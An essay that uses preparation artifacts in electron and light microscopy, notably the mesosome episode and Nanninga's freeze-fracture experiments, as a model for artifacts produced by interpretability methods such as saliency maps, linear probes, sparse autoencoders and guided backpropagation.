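# Preparation artifacts in microscopy as a model for artifacts of interpretability methods

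## What a microscope slide and an interpretability result have in common

A preparation artifact in microscopy is a structure in a specimen that the preparation created or altered. Biologists have had to watch for these artifacts for as long as they have cut and stained tissue. They prepare specimens because most living cells are nearly transparent and a conventional electron microscope cannot image living cells at all. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has a similar problem. The inside of a network is a mass of numbers that nobody can read directly, so researchers process them into something they can study, such as a picture, an accuracy score or a list of labelled concepts. In both fields, anyone reading a result has to ask how much of it came from the processing.

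### From tissue to image

To image the inside of a cell with an electron microscope, a technician first fixes the tissue to stop decay and keep its structure in place. Glutaraldehyde links the proteins together, and osmium tetroxide holds the fatty membranes. Because the inside of the microscope is a vacuum, the technician then replaces the water in the tissue with increasingly strong baths of alcohol or acetone, and replaces that solvent with liquid resin, which hardens into a block. The technician cuts the block into sections less than a tenth of a micrometre thick with a glass or diamond knife and floats them onto a small metal grid, which serves the same purpose as the glass slide in a light microscope. Biological material scatters electrons weakly, so the technician stains the sections with salts of uranium and lead. When the beam passes through a section, the dark parts of the picture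 are mostly places where heavy metal has settled.

Specimens for an ordinary light microscope are prepared in a similar way, with wax in place of resin. The University of Basel's *Artifacts*, a page that accompanies a collection of tissue sections, says that artifacts can arise at every step, such as folds and cracks from cutting, air bubbles, and crystals of dye. It adds that looking at another part of the specimen nearly always avoids them. This works when the damage is local, but it would not have worked for the mesosome, a pouch of bacterial membrane that microscopists saw repeatedly and later traced to chemical fixation.

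*Artifacts in Histological and Cytological Preparations*, a guide by Rolls, Farmer and Hall on the website of the equipment maker Leica Biosystems, defines an artifact as "a structure that is not normally present in the living tissue". Applying this definition means comparing the slide with living tissue, which the microscopist could not see in the first place.

### From network to result

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on new numbers called activations. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 26 layers, and each passes on 2,304 numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). Software can copy all of these numbers exactly, but people learn little from reading them directly. Attribution maps, probes and sparse autoencoders are three ways of getting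 something readable out of a network.

A gradient attribution map starts from one input and one output. Suppose the input x is a photograph and f(x) is the score that the network gives to "dog". For each pixel xᵢ the method computes

Sᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

which is how fast the score changes as that pixel changes a little. Backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies gradients during training, yields all of these values in one pass back through the network, and a program paints them as an image with the large values bright. The review *Deep Learning in Electron Microscopy* (2020) counts this family of methods, under the name of saliency, among the most popular ways of explaining a network, and puts the case for it modestly: the gradients correlate with the importance of the inputs. A map of this kind gives sensitivity to small changes. People tend to read it as showing which parts of the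 photograph the network recognised the dog by, which is a stronger claim. Drawing the map also throws information away. If f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂, the map has the values 3 and 1, and a viewer cannot tell from it that the second pixel counts against "dog".

A linear probe looks for one chosen property in the activations. The researcher collects the activations h for many inputs with known labels, say film reviews marked positive or negative, and trains a small classifier on them:

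p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ maps the total into the range from 0 to 1, so p can be read as a probability. If the probe labels new reviews correctly, the researcher concludes that the layer carries information about sentiment. The reviews must be new because, with 2,304 activations per review and only 300 reviews, some choice of w will almost always fit any set of labels, even random ones. Success on new reviews still shows only that a linear classifier can extract the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information that a network represents from the information that its later computation uses, and cites earlier experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

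The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a response to a difficulty with single neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. One explanation for such neurons is superposition: a network may store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, and using only a few directions at a time. An SAE is a second network that tries to recover the directions. In the standard form, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write out, an encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds x from the list:

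z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction, and that element of the dictionary is a latent, though many papers call it a feature. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over a great many activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up how strongly the latents are active, and λ sets how heavily that activity is penalized. Some newer designs cap the number of active latents directly. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of 73,728 latents, 32 for each activation dimension, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. They trained each dictionary on 500 million tokens. After training, someone names each latent by reading the passages on which it is most active, though a language model now often does the reading. Early work of this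 kind found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't measure whether its latents are meaningful. The tutorial *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders* describes interpretable latents as a side effect of optimizing for sparsity and reconstruction, and a small calculation shows how this can fail. Take the activation vector (3, 4). A dictionary with one latent along each axis reconstructs it perfectly with z = (3, 4), at a penalty of 7λ. A dictionary with a single latent in the direction (0.6, 0.8) also reconstructs it perfectly, with z = 5 and a penalty of 5λ. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so only the penalty differs. If the network keeps two separate concepts on the two axes, and they often occur together in these proportions, the loss is still lower for the dictionary that merges them. *Resurrecting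 the Salmon* (2025), on SAEs for narrow subject areas, reports an argument to this effect by Till (2024) and adds that newer designs and training techniques have eased the problem somewhat.

Researchers may not need this extra step. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE latents. They then traced circuits through the neurons themselves, which is like imaging a specimen after one fewer treatment.

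### What counts as a method artifact

A method artifact is a structure in an interpretability result that would appear even if the network had not learned what researchers take the result to show. Whether a structure is an artifact therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. Suppose an SAE has a latent that is active only on the word "river". The latent may be an artifact if researchers take it to show that the network has learned a concept of rivers, but it is good evidence that the activations carry information about which word was in the input.

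*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, treats measuring one quantity and making a claim about another as a failure in its own right. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They had not corrected for testing very many patches of its brain at once, so some patches seemed to respond to emotion.

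A structure in an interpretability result can come from any of four places, and often from more than one:

- The method: its loss function, its random starting point, its way of drawing or labelling what it finds. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites work by Paulo and Belrose (2025) in which SAEs with the same model and the same data, differing only in their random start, learned substantially different sets of features. That does not make either set false, since each run might catch a different part of what is there, but the list a researcher ends up with depends partly on the draw.
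- The input data. Some words are common and others rare, and certain words keep company. A procedure that looks for recurring patterns in a network's response to text will find some that were already in the text.
- The untrained architecture. Before training has changed a single weight, the wiring already transforms inputs in a regular way, so that the same word in the same setting gives the same activations.
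- Training, which is what most claims about a network are about.

Pathologists sort their observations in much the same way. NIH's training module *Artifacts in Histopathology* (2025) is for people who examine dead animals to find changes that a test substance caused during life. It lists artifacts from the post-mortem examination, such as rough handling and autolysis (the tissue digesting itself after death), separately from artifacts of later processing, such as tears and vacuolation (small clear holes in the tissue). Some poisons also produce such holes in living animals, so a pathologist who sees them needs some way to choose between at least two possible causes.

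That a model did not learn a feature is a weaker finding than that the method created it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and the researchers scored how well the description picked out the text on which the latent was active. In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. The random networks had learned nothing, so their latents cannot be evidence of learning, but this does not show that the SAE created them.

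A further control counts against that conclusion. Heap and colleagues replaced the vector for each token entering the trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same word arrived as a different vector every time. The scores dropped to near chance. If an SAE could produce describable latents from any input, it should have done so here too. The latents from the random networks tended to be active on only one token or a few, and those tokens were in the text. A network with random weights still preserves some information about its input, and Heap and colleagues allow that the SAE may be representing that simple computation faithfully. The structure came from the data by way of the architecture. It can be called an artifact if the claim was about learning, as long as the word doesn't imply that the SAE put it there.

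A comparison with a randomized network can therefore answer only one of the questions. If the trained network gives a clearly stronger result, training contributed something. If it does not, the method, the data and the architecture all remain possible explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a wider set of comparisons for this reason: resetting a single block of the network, rotating the activations at random, or running the method on checkpoints from partway through training. Each removes something different, and none takes much compute compared with training a large model.

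### The microscope comparison in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers have compared their tools with microscopes for years, but they have mostly had the instrument in mind and seldom the slide. "Zoom In", an essay by Olah and colleagues, is the fullest early version of the comparison. It likens the state of neural network research to the moment when microscopes first let people see cells, and proposes studying individual neurons and connections as patiently as biologists study cells. Its argument is also modeled on cell theory. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells, and the third, that cells form freely in the way crystals do, was badly wrong. "Zoom In" makes three claims about neural networks, and acknowledges that one might also be wrong: that features, which correspond to directions in the activations, are the basic units of a network; that weights join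 features into circuits; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" uses the history of the microscope as a source of encouragement. It says that the instrument languished for around fifty years before Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, and that the discovery of cells changed the world even though it was a qualitative result. The paper takes the risk of misreading a neuron seriously. It gives seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, one of which is that a curve detector with weights set by hand behaves like the original. It doesn't discuss how specimens are prepared for the microscope, though Hooke's work offered an example. He first saw cells in cork that he had sliced thin with a penknife, and he drew the walls that dead cells had left behind.

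In a second version of the comparison, the network is part of the instrument. A July 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the publication series of Anthropic's interpretability team, suggests using interpretability methods as "a microscope of sorts" on networks trained with biological data, in the hope of learning biology from what the networks have picked up. The note credits the idea to something Olah wrote in 2015. The source of a false structure would be harder to trace in that arrangement, because the network itself might have introduced it before any interpretability method was applied.

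In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, which examine the steps its language model Claude takes to reach an answer, and announced them as progress towards a "microscope" for AI. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) says that "like any microscope, our tools are limited in what they can see", and reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Anthropic also warned in the announcement that the tools might add something of their own, since the mechanisms they show "may have some artifacts based on our tools". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper, explains that the researchers trace circuits in a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for the original that may work by different mechanisms.

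Lindsey and colleagues also qualified the comparison with biology. They noted that cells are well defined, whereas the notion of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as the tools improve. This difference is a serious problem for identifying artifacts. A biologist who suspects a stain can check it against what other kinds of evidence have established about cells, but a researcher who suspects an SAE has much less to check against, because SAEs and related methods have considerably shaped the working idea of a feature.

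No work published up to the start of December 2026 seems to compare interpretability methods explicitly with fixing, drying, staining and cutting, though a passing remark would be easy to miss. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, called for a theory of artifacts in deep learning, but was concerned with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a network. Hu and colleagues come closest. Their most basic principle is that inference about mechanisms is "measurement-dependent", so researchers should first ask how much of an interpretation depends on the way they measured. Their evidence comes from interpretability itself. For instance, attribution maps can show compelling structure that is only weakly tied to the network's computation. The older science they compare with interpretability is neuroscience, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*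 likewise draws on brain scanning.

Brains resemble artificial networks more closely than microscope slides do, since both compute. But microscopy is a better model than neuroscience's dead salmon for the artifacts that are hardest to catch. The salmon's apparent brain responses in an fMRI scan were flukes, and a standard statistical correction removes them. A structure that a fixative creates appears every time anyone uses that fixative, as large and as clear as a real one. Repeating the same protocol will not expose it, so microscopists had to change the preparation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same kind of artifact in networks, where an effect is large compared with chance but unremarkable compared with what a randomized network gives.

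## How fixing, drying, staining and cutting create structures

A preparation step can distort or remove a structure that was in the living specimen, or add one that was not. Most of these artifacts show some sign of their origin. The damage may follow the path of the knife or of the retreating water, or the tissue may lack the reactions that a living animal would have had. Microscopists recognized no such sign in the mesosome, and they took it for a part of the bacterial cell for more than fifteen years before Nanne Nanninga's experiments cast doubt on it.

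### What each step does to the specimen

Chemical fixation is slow compared with what goes on in a cell. The fixative reacts with the tissue as it diffuses inwards, so the middle of a sample hardens last. Meanwhile the cell dies, its membranes start to leak, and water moves. According to UNSW Embryology's teaching page *Histology Artifacts*, a fixative solution more concentrated than the cell's own fluid can shrink the cell, and a more dilute one can swell it. When a membrane-bound compartment shrinks, its contents lose water but its membrane keeps the same area. The surface area of a sphere grows as the two-thirds power of its volume, so a spherical compartment that loses half its volume needs only 63% of its original membrane, and the rest has to fold.

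*Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* (Grados-Torrez, López-Iglesias and colleagues, 2021) reports what looks like a fixation artifact in plant cells. OSER, or organized smooth endoplasmic reticulum, is a dense mass of internal membrane that cells build when they make too much of certain proteins. The researchers induced it in the leaves of *Arabidopsis* and a relative of tobacco. They fixed some samples in aldehyde for 24 hours, then treated them with osmium tetroxide and acetone. They froze others under high pressure, which holds the water in place, before treating them with osmium, starting at −90 °C. The chemically fixed samples contained tightly convoluted membranes in a repeating, crystal-like pattern. This pattern never appeared in the frozen samples, whose membranes were smooth and swollen, with irregular spaces.

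The membrane spacing suggests that slow fixation drained the cavities inside the membranes. These cavities differed in size between the two preparations, but the gap between neighbouring membranes on the side facing the cytoplasm was about 10 to 15 nanometres in both. The tobacco samples also differed in their embedding resin, but the *Arabidopsis* samples did not, and they showed the same difference in structure. Light microscopy of living cells also supported the frozen version, since the OSER moved and changed shape, which a rigid crystal would be unlikely to do.

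Air drying does its damage at the surface of the retreating water. A curved water surface of radius r exerts a pressure of

ΔP = 2γ/r

where γ is the surface tension, about 0.072 newtons per metre for water. At a radius of 100 nanometres this comes to 1.4 million pascals, or roughly 14 atmospheres. Forces of that size can flatten a cell and pull its fine projections down into clumps, so a microscopist who sees hairs stuck together at their tips, or a cell lying collapsed like an empty bag, suspects the drying. The remedy is to avoid having a surface at all. In critical-point drying, the technician replaces the water with a fluid such as liquid carbon dioxide and then heats it under pressure until liquid and gas become a single phase. Kondo and Hipkaeo (2025), in *Lessons from Literature of Prominent Pioneers in the Early Days*, a history of electron microscopy in cell biology, date the commercial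 equipment to the early 1970s.

The knife pushes on the block as it cuts, which makes the section a little shorter along the direction of cutting. If the section is 10% shorter, a round vesicle 100 nanometres across becomes an ellipse of 90 by 100. The short axes of all the ellipses in the section point the same way, regardless of how the surrounding tissue is oriented. If a technician turns the block by ninety degrees and cuts again, the short axes also turn relative to the tissue. A vibrating blade leaves parallel bands like a Venetian blind, which NIH lists among the artifacts that a pathologist can usually work around when reading the section or remove by recutting.

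The angle of the cut can mislead even when the tissue keeps its shape. A layer of thickness t appears t/cos θ thick when the cut is tilted θ from perpendicular to the layer, so a 60-degree tilt doubles its apparent thickness. In an NIH example, a normal rat stomach seems to have an overgrown lining for this reason.

Stains and fixatives can add structure. Kondo and Hipkaeo note that osmium tetroxide and the heavy-metal stains were already notorious in the 1950s for leaving tiny random deposits that had not been in the specimen. Deposits of this kind ignore the anatomy. They lie across cell boundaries and on bare resin as readily as on tissue, and under a light microscope they often come into focus at a slightly different height. Tools add material too. The saw that opens a skull can carry bone fragments into the brain, where they generally stay in the surface layers, and a microtome can drag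 red blood cells into the air spaces of a lung. (Microscopists can also create structure after the specimen has left the bench, by averaging noise until it resembles the image they were looking for.)

Structures that preparation removes are harder to notice than structures it creates. Alcohol and the solvents that follow it dissolve fat, so a fat cell in a wax section usually looks like an empty ring. A structure that takes up too little stain can't be seen either. Occasionally, removing some material makes what remains easier to see. In 1945, Keith Porter and colleagues published electron micrographs of whole cultured cells, which showed a "lace-like reticulum" (now called the endoplasmic reticulum) running through the cytoplasm. Kondo and Hipkaeo think it stood out partly because long fixation and washing had accidentally extracted some of the surrounding protein.

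Living tissue reacts to injury and dead tissue does not, so pathologists also look for a reaction when judging whether damage is an artifact. In the NIH module, crushed liver cells stain a deep pink that could be mistaken for cell death, but there is no inflammation or swelling around them. A retina that detached during processing looks much like one that detached in life, except that the pigment cells behind it are still flat and evenly spaced. After a true detachment, those cells swell and round up, or inflammatory cells and debris collect in the gap. A trained network has no inflammatory response, but if it uses a structure, that structure should affect later layers, and researchers can look for those effects by intervention.

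### Candidate counterparts in interpretability

Each of these artifacts has a plausible counterpart in interpretability methods. The pairings below are suggestions, and some fit better than others.

| Preparation artifact | Kind | Candidate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Membranes folding during slow fixation | Distorted | An SAE latent that merges two concepts because they often occur together |
| Collapse in air drying | Distorted | A two-dimensional plot of activations, where distant points can land side by side |
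| Compression along the knife | Distorted | SAE latents that read too low because the loss penalizes activity |
| Stain and pigment deposits | Added | A probe that learns to work out a property the network never worked out |
| Extraction, or poor uptake of stain | Missing | Weakly active concepts that the SAE's penalty sets to zero |

The knife is probably the closest match, because the error has a known direction and a size that researchers can estimate. Suppose an activation vector is a times some direction of length one, and the SAE's dictionary contains exactly that direction. For a latent value z, the loss given earlier reduces to

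(a − z)² + λz

which is lowest at z = a − λ/2 when a is greater than λ/2, and at z = 0 otherwise. With λ = 2, concepts present at strengths 10, 3 and 0.8 come out as 9, 2 and 0. The first two read low by the same amount, which a researcher could correct. The third has vanished, and no correction applied to the output will bring it back. Real dictionaries have thousands of overlapping latents, so the shift is less tidy than this, and SAEs that cap the number of active latents instead of penalizing activity do not have it in this form.

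The drying comparison is looser because a physical force collapses the cell, whereas a plot only leaves dimensions out, and a researcher can always go back to the full vectors. The fixation comparison has the most serious consequences. Fixation and the interpretability method compared to it both rearrange real material, and the result can look more orderly than the original.

### The mesosome

In 1953 George Chapman and James Hillier cut some of the early thin sections of bacteria and saw dense bodies near the edge of *Bacillus cereus* cells, which they called peripheral bodies. They speculated that these bodies helped build the new wall that forms across a dividing cell, because the bodies lay close to it. According to Higgins and Daneo-Moore (1974), in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells*, Chapman and Hillier were almost certainly looking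 at mesosomes but could not yet make out the membranes inside.

The pictures improved in 1958, when Antoinette Ryter, Eduard Kellenberger and colleagues published an osmium tetroxide fixation procedure that gave reproducible images of the interior of bacteria. In 1960 Fitz-James described a membranous body in the middle of *Bacillus megaterium* and named it the mesosome, or middle body. Woutera van Iterson published a study of the same structures in 1961. She called them chondrioids because she supposed they were the bacterial version of mitochondria.

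The most influential role that biologists proposed for the mesosome was attaching DNA to the cell membrane. A bacterium has no spindle to pull its copied chromosomes apart. In 1963 Jacob, Brenner and Cuzin suggested that each copy is attached to the membrane, and that new membrane growing between the two attachment points separates them. Electron micrographs of *Bacillus subtilis* seemed to show this attachment, since mesosomes often touched the nucleoid, the region that holds the DNA. Ryter used series of consecutive sections to develop a model in which the mesosome ties the nucleoid to the membrane and then divides in two, with each half taking one chromosome. DNA attachment remained a popular research topic for decades.

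By 1974, the proposed functions of mesosomes also included energy production, secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation, nitrification and spore formation. Biochemists had found no enzyme or other chemical marker unique to mesosomes, so they could not confidently purify them. Higgins and Daneo-Moore, who believed mesosomes were real, admitted that most of the proposals were based on the location and number of mesosomes in cells carrying out a particular activity. Researchers name SAE latents on rather similar evidence.

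Mesosomes showed none of the usual signs of an artifact. They had a consistent position and shape, often attached to the new cross wall by a stalk, and appeared in several species and different laboratories.

### Nanninga's experiment

Around 1967, Nanninga, who worked in van Iterson's laboratory, began to study *B. subtilis* by freeze-fracture, a technique from Zürich that needs no chemical fixation. The microscopist freezes living cells, breaks the frozen material open in a vacuum, and evaporates a metal such as platinum onto the broken face at an angle, then cleans away the cells and examines the metal replica. Yeast cells frozen for this purpose could go on growing after they thawed, so the replicas were made from cells about as close to their living state as electron microscopy could then get.

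The new technique might have had its own artifacts, and microscopists did not yet agree on how to read its images. Its inventors thought that the break ran along the surfaces of membranes, but in 1966 Daniel Branton presented evidence that it split them down the middle. As one check, Nanninga made replicas of both halves of the same break, which meant finding the same bacterium on two separate grids. Nanninga (2023) recalls in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’* that he printed each grid at about ten square metres, laid the prints on the library floor, and walked over them until he found a match. The results supported Branton's interpretation.

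Unfixed *B. subtilis* cells showed no mesosomes when freeze-fractured. This result alone could not show whether fixation was responsible, because thin sections and freeze-fracture replicas differ in fixation, dehydration, resin, cutting and staining. Any of those differences might have made mesosomes appear in one or disappear from the other. But when cells were fixed with osmium tetroxide by the standard procedure, then frozen, fractured and replicated like the rest, mesosomes appeared. Both batches were imaged the same way and differed only in fixation, so fixation had to account for the difference. Nanninga (1969), in *Preservation of the Ultrastructure of Bacillus subtilis by Chemical Fixation*, reported that the same treatment could also visibly change the nucleoplasm, the part of the cell that contains the DNA.

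Nanninga remembers that colleagues reacted to this with disbelief at conferences and sometimes with open hostility. He ended a 1971 paper by advising only that "some care is needed in drawing conclusions concerning the structure of mesosomes", which he now describes as a softened version of what he thought. The head of his laboratory had helped to make mesosomes famous. In *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, Woldringh (2023), who was a doctoral student in the same laboratory, remembers "emotional and unsolvable discussions" there about the micrographs.

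Some of the resistance was reasonable. The experiment showed that fixation made mesosomes visible, but not whether it created them. They might have been there all along, either too fragile to survive freezing or too hard to see in a fracture. Nobody doubted that bacteria have DNA, yet the nucleoid, the region that contains it, was also sometimes indistinct in freeze-fractured cells, probably because of ice crystals, according to Woldringh.

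Higgins and Daneo-Moore supported this objection with counts from *Streptococcus faecalis*. They treated the cells in various ways before freezing and, for most treatments, scored at least 50 lengthwise fractures through the middle of a cell. The figures are the percentage of fractures that showed a mesosome.

| Treatment before freezing | No glycerol | 20% glycerol added |
|---|---|---|
| None, cells kept at 37 °C | 2 | 27 |
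| None, cells poured over ice | 6 | 50 |
| Glutaraldehyde | 72 | 63 |
| Osmium tetroxide | 65 | 55 |

The average across all their unfixed samples without glycerol was about 5%, so they had reproduced Nanninga's contrast in another species. (They reported that he had seen a few mesosomes in unfixed cells, but he recalls that he could show none.) They argued that the fracture usually cuts straight across a mesosome in an unfixed cell, making it hard to recognize, but more often follows its surface in a fixed cell. Glycerol is not a fixative, yet it raised the count from 6% to 50% in chilled cells, which they took to mean that it changed how the mesosomes fractured.

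Critics of mesosomes have to explain why they appear in glycerol-treated cells without any fixative. But strong glycerol draws water out of cells, at least at first, and chilling also disturbed them, so these cells were hardly a better guide to the living state than the fixed ones. The least disturbed cells had the fewest mesosomes. The 65% figure for osmium also needs caution, because it came from the cleanest fractures. In most of the osmium experiments, the cells broke badly and the count was between 8% and 14%.

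Higgins and Daneo-Moore also tested Nanninga's suggestion that fixation might create a mesosome by unbalancing a dying cell's metabolism so that it produces extra membrane. They measured the uptake of radioactive ingredients for DNA, RNA, protein and membrane lipids, and found that both fixatives stopped all of it. This is strong evidence against new membrane growth, but it does not rule out the folding of existing membrane, which needs no synthesis. Grados-Torrez and colleagues later proposed such folding for OSER.

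Evidence that mesosomes were artifacts accumulated over the following decade. In 1976, Silva and colleagues published extensive electron-microscope and biochemical experiments on how mesosomes vary with chemical fixation, and in 1981 Ebersold, Cordier and Lüthy called them "method dependent artifacts" in their paper's title. By the later 1980s, microscopists could freeze bacteria fast enough to avoid chemical fixation, and most concluded that living cells have no mesosomes. A few researchers still consider the evidence inconclusive, and philosophers of science have argued since the 1990s about what settled the question.

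### Suspects that turned out to be real

Researchers can also mistake a real structure for a preparation artifact. In the late nineteenth century, Camillo Golgi used metal salts that blacken parts of the tissue and described a net-like structure inside nerve cells, now called the Golgi apparatus. Its existence was disputed until the mid-1950s. According to Kondo and Hipkaeo, the doubters thought that silver and osmium were settling on different things in different cells. Two of the doubters were George Palade and Albert Claude, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on the organization of the cell. In 1949 they suggested that the Golgi apparatus was a set of myelin figures, which are whorls of fatty material that form during preparation.

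Early electron microscopy did not settle the dispute. In 1945, Porter and colleagues saw dense bodies of about the right size and position, but osmium had made them too dark to show anything inside. In the early 1950s, several groups independently examined thin sections and found stacks of flattened membranes with vesicles around them. They also found that metallic osmium collected in the flattened membranes, which tied these membranes to the structure Golgi had stained. The doubters had been right that the black network was a deposit of metal, but wrong to infer that there was no definite structure underneath.

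Microscopists also suspected that ribosomes were artifacts, though that dispute was shorter. Ribosomes are too small to see with a light microscope, have no membrane, and look like the specks that osmium leaves behind. Microscopists therefore fixed cells with aldehydes and no osmium. This preserved the cells badly, but the particles were still there in the expected numbers and places. They also sat on membranes in rows, spirals and rosettes, and were absent from mature red blood cells. Biochemists then recovered particles of similar size from fresh, unfixed cells and showed that they were rich in RNA.

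Mesosomes would have passed the aldehyde test, since in the counts above glutaraldehyde without osmium gave mesosomes in 72% of fractures, slightly more than osmium did. Changing the fixative works well for detecting a deposit of osmium but poorly for detecting damage that many fixatives cause. The ribosome had much better support from the biochemists, whose particles had never been fixed, and the mesosome lacked this kind of evidence.

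Kondo and Hipkaeo propose, as working criteria, that a real structure should appear whatever the preparation and cell type and should make physical sense, and that it often has a regular pattern. They also suggest that beauty may be the final test. The UNSW Embryology page gives students the opposite advice: "if it looks interesting, it is probably an artefact!" Regularity does help identify scattered stain and the vacuoles that form in liver after death, which vary more in size and shape than genuine fat vacuoles. The OSER experiment is a counterexample, because the fixative produced the crystal-like pattern and the untidy version was closer to the living structure. The same caution applies to a tidy SAE dictionary, since the loss rewards sparsity.

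### Artifacts that carry information

Mesosomes still appear in the literature, now usually as "mesosome-like structures" in damaged bacteria. Tanabe, Takasu and colleagues (2022), in *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont*, grew *B. subtilis* with and without diaphorin, a toxin made by a bacterium that lives inside a sap-sucking insect. They prepared both groups with the same aldehydes and osmium. The treated cells frequently contained mesosome-like structures, and some were full of them, while such membranes were not conspicuous in the untreated cells. The researchers give no counts, but they had other evidence of harm that did not depend on electron microscopy. After twelve hours, the treated cultures held about a hundredth as many cells as the untreated ones, and under a light microscope the treated cells averaged 21.5 micrometres in length, compared with 4.6 for the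 untreated cells.

Tanabe and colleagues accept that chemical fixatives induce mesosomes, but conclude that those in their micrographs reflect diaphorin's effect on the bacteria. Diaphorin may have folded the membranes while the cells were alive, or it may have weakened them so that the fixative folded them more easily. In either case, diaphorin causes the difference between treated and untreated cells. Nanninga's design would distinguish the two explanations, because treated cells frozen without fixation should show folds only if diaphorin itself made them. *Potential antivirulence and antibiofilm activities of sub-MIC of oxacillin* reports a similar difference in drug-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* at an eighth of the antibiotic dose needed to stop growth, though the micrographs come from a single strain.

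Higgins and Daneo-Moore argued that mesosomes must be part of the cell because they changed in size when the cell's chemistry was disturbed. For example, chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that blocks protein synthesis, nearly doubled the average area of mesosome membrane in a section. But if fixation makes mesosomes out of existing membrane, anything that alters the membrane beforehand could alter the mesosomes too. The measurement was good evidence that chloramphenicol had changed the bacteria, but much weaker evidence that untreated bacteria contain mesosomes.

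In 1979, Wolosewick and Porter described the microtrabeculae, a lattice of fine strands in the cytoplasm. After a long dispute about whether the strands existed, Kondo offered a similar interpretation in 2010, proposing that they reflect how concentrated the protein in the cytoplasm is and whether it has set into a gel.

Interpretability researchers could use method artifacts in the same way if they compare networks under identical treatment. If they train SAEs on two networks with the same text, dictionary size and set of random starting points, and a latent keeps appearing for one network and never for the other, the networks differ in some way that affects the SAEs. Researchers can report that difference without claiming that the latent is part of either network, since it might not correspond to anything a network uses.

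## Evidence from derivation: what a method's mathematics puts into its results

Comparing two specimens given the same treatment lets a microscopist work around an artifact without explaining it. A microscopist who knows the chemistry can sometimes predict the artifact, for example that a cell will shrink if the fixative is too concentrated. Interpretability researchers are in a better position to make such predictions, because their methods consist entirely of equations. They can imagine a network with contents they choose, then use algebra to derive what the method would output. This has exposed faults in attribution maps and SAEs, including some in methods that people had been using for years.

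### Guided backpropagation returns the image

Plain gradient maps are noisy, so researchers have often altered the backward pass to get cleaner ones. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, alters only the way the signal travels back through a ReLU. Suppose the ReLU received the number u on the way forward, and the signal r reaches it on the way back. The two rules are:

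- Ordinary gradient: pass on r if u > 0, otherwise pass on 0.
- Guided backpropagation: pass on r if u > 0 and r > 0, otherwise pass on 0.

The extra condition removes negative signals at every ReLU. The resulting maps are much sharper, and people can usually recognize the animal in the photograph from them.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why guided backpropagation's images are sharp. The analysis began with a small network with random weights. Each filter w takes a small patch y of the image and outputs ReLU(w·y). For each class, a final layer multiplies each output by a weight v and adds up the results. The gradient for the patch is the sum of v times w over the filters with nonzero output. Guided backpropagation computes the same sum but leaves out every filter with a negative v.

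Two pixels and four filters are enough to show the effect. Let the patch be (1, 0), and let the filters that respond to it be (0.92, 0.38), (0.38, 0.92), (0.92, −0.38) and (0.38, −0.92). Suppose the "dog" score gives them the weights 1, −1, −1 and 1, and the "cat" score gives them the opposite weights.

| Class | Ordinary gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (0, −1.08) | (1.30, −0.54) |
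| "cat" | (0, 1.08) | (1.30, 0.54) |

The ordinary gradients for the two classes are exact opposites, as they should be. Both guided results point mostly along the patch. A filter responds only if its dot product with the patch is positive, so every filter left in the guided sum adds a positive component along the patch. With many filters pointing in random directions, their components perpendicular to the patch cancel and the patch remains. In the ordinary gradient, the components along the patch also cancel because the weights are both positive and negative, which leaves noise.

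Nie and colleagues proved that, with enough filters, the guided map of such a network is approximately the input image, whichever class the researcher asks about. The proof assumes three layers and independent Gaussian weights with a mean of zero. The number of filters needed depends on their size. About a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1 if each covers three by three pixels in three colours. In a network where every hidden neuron took the whole image as input, 70,000 neurons reproduced the image less accurately than 64 small filters did.

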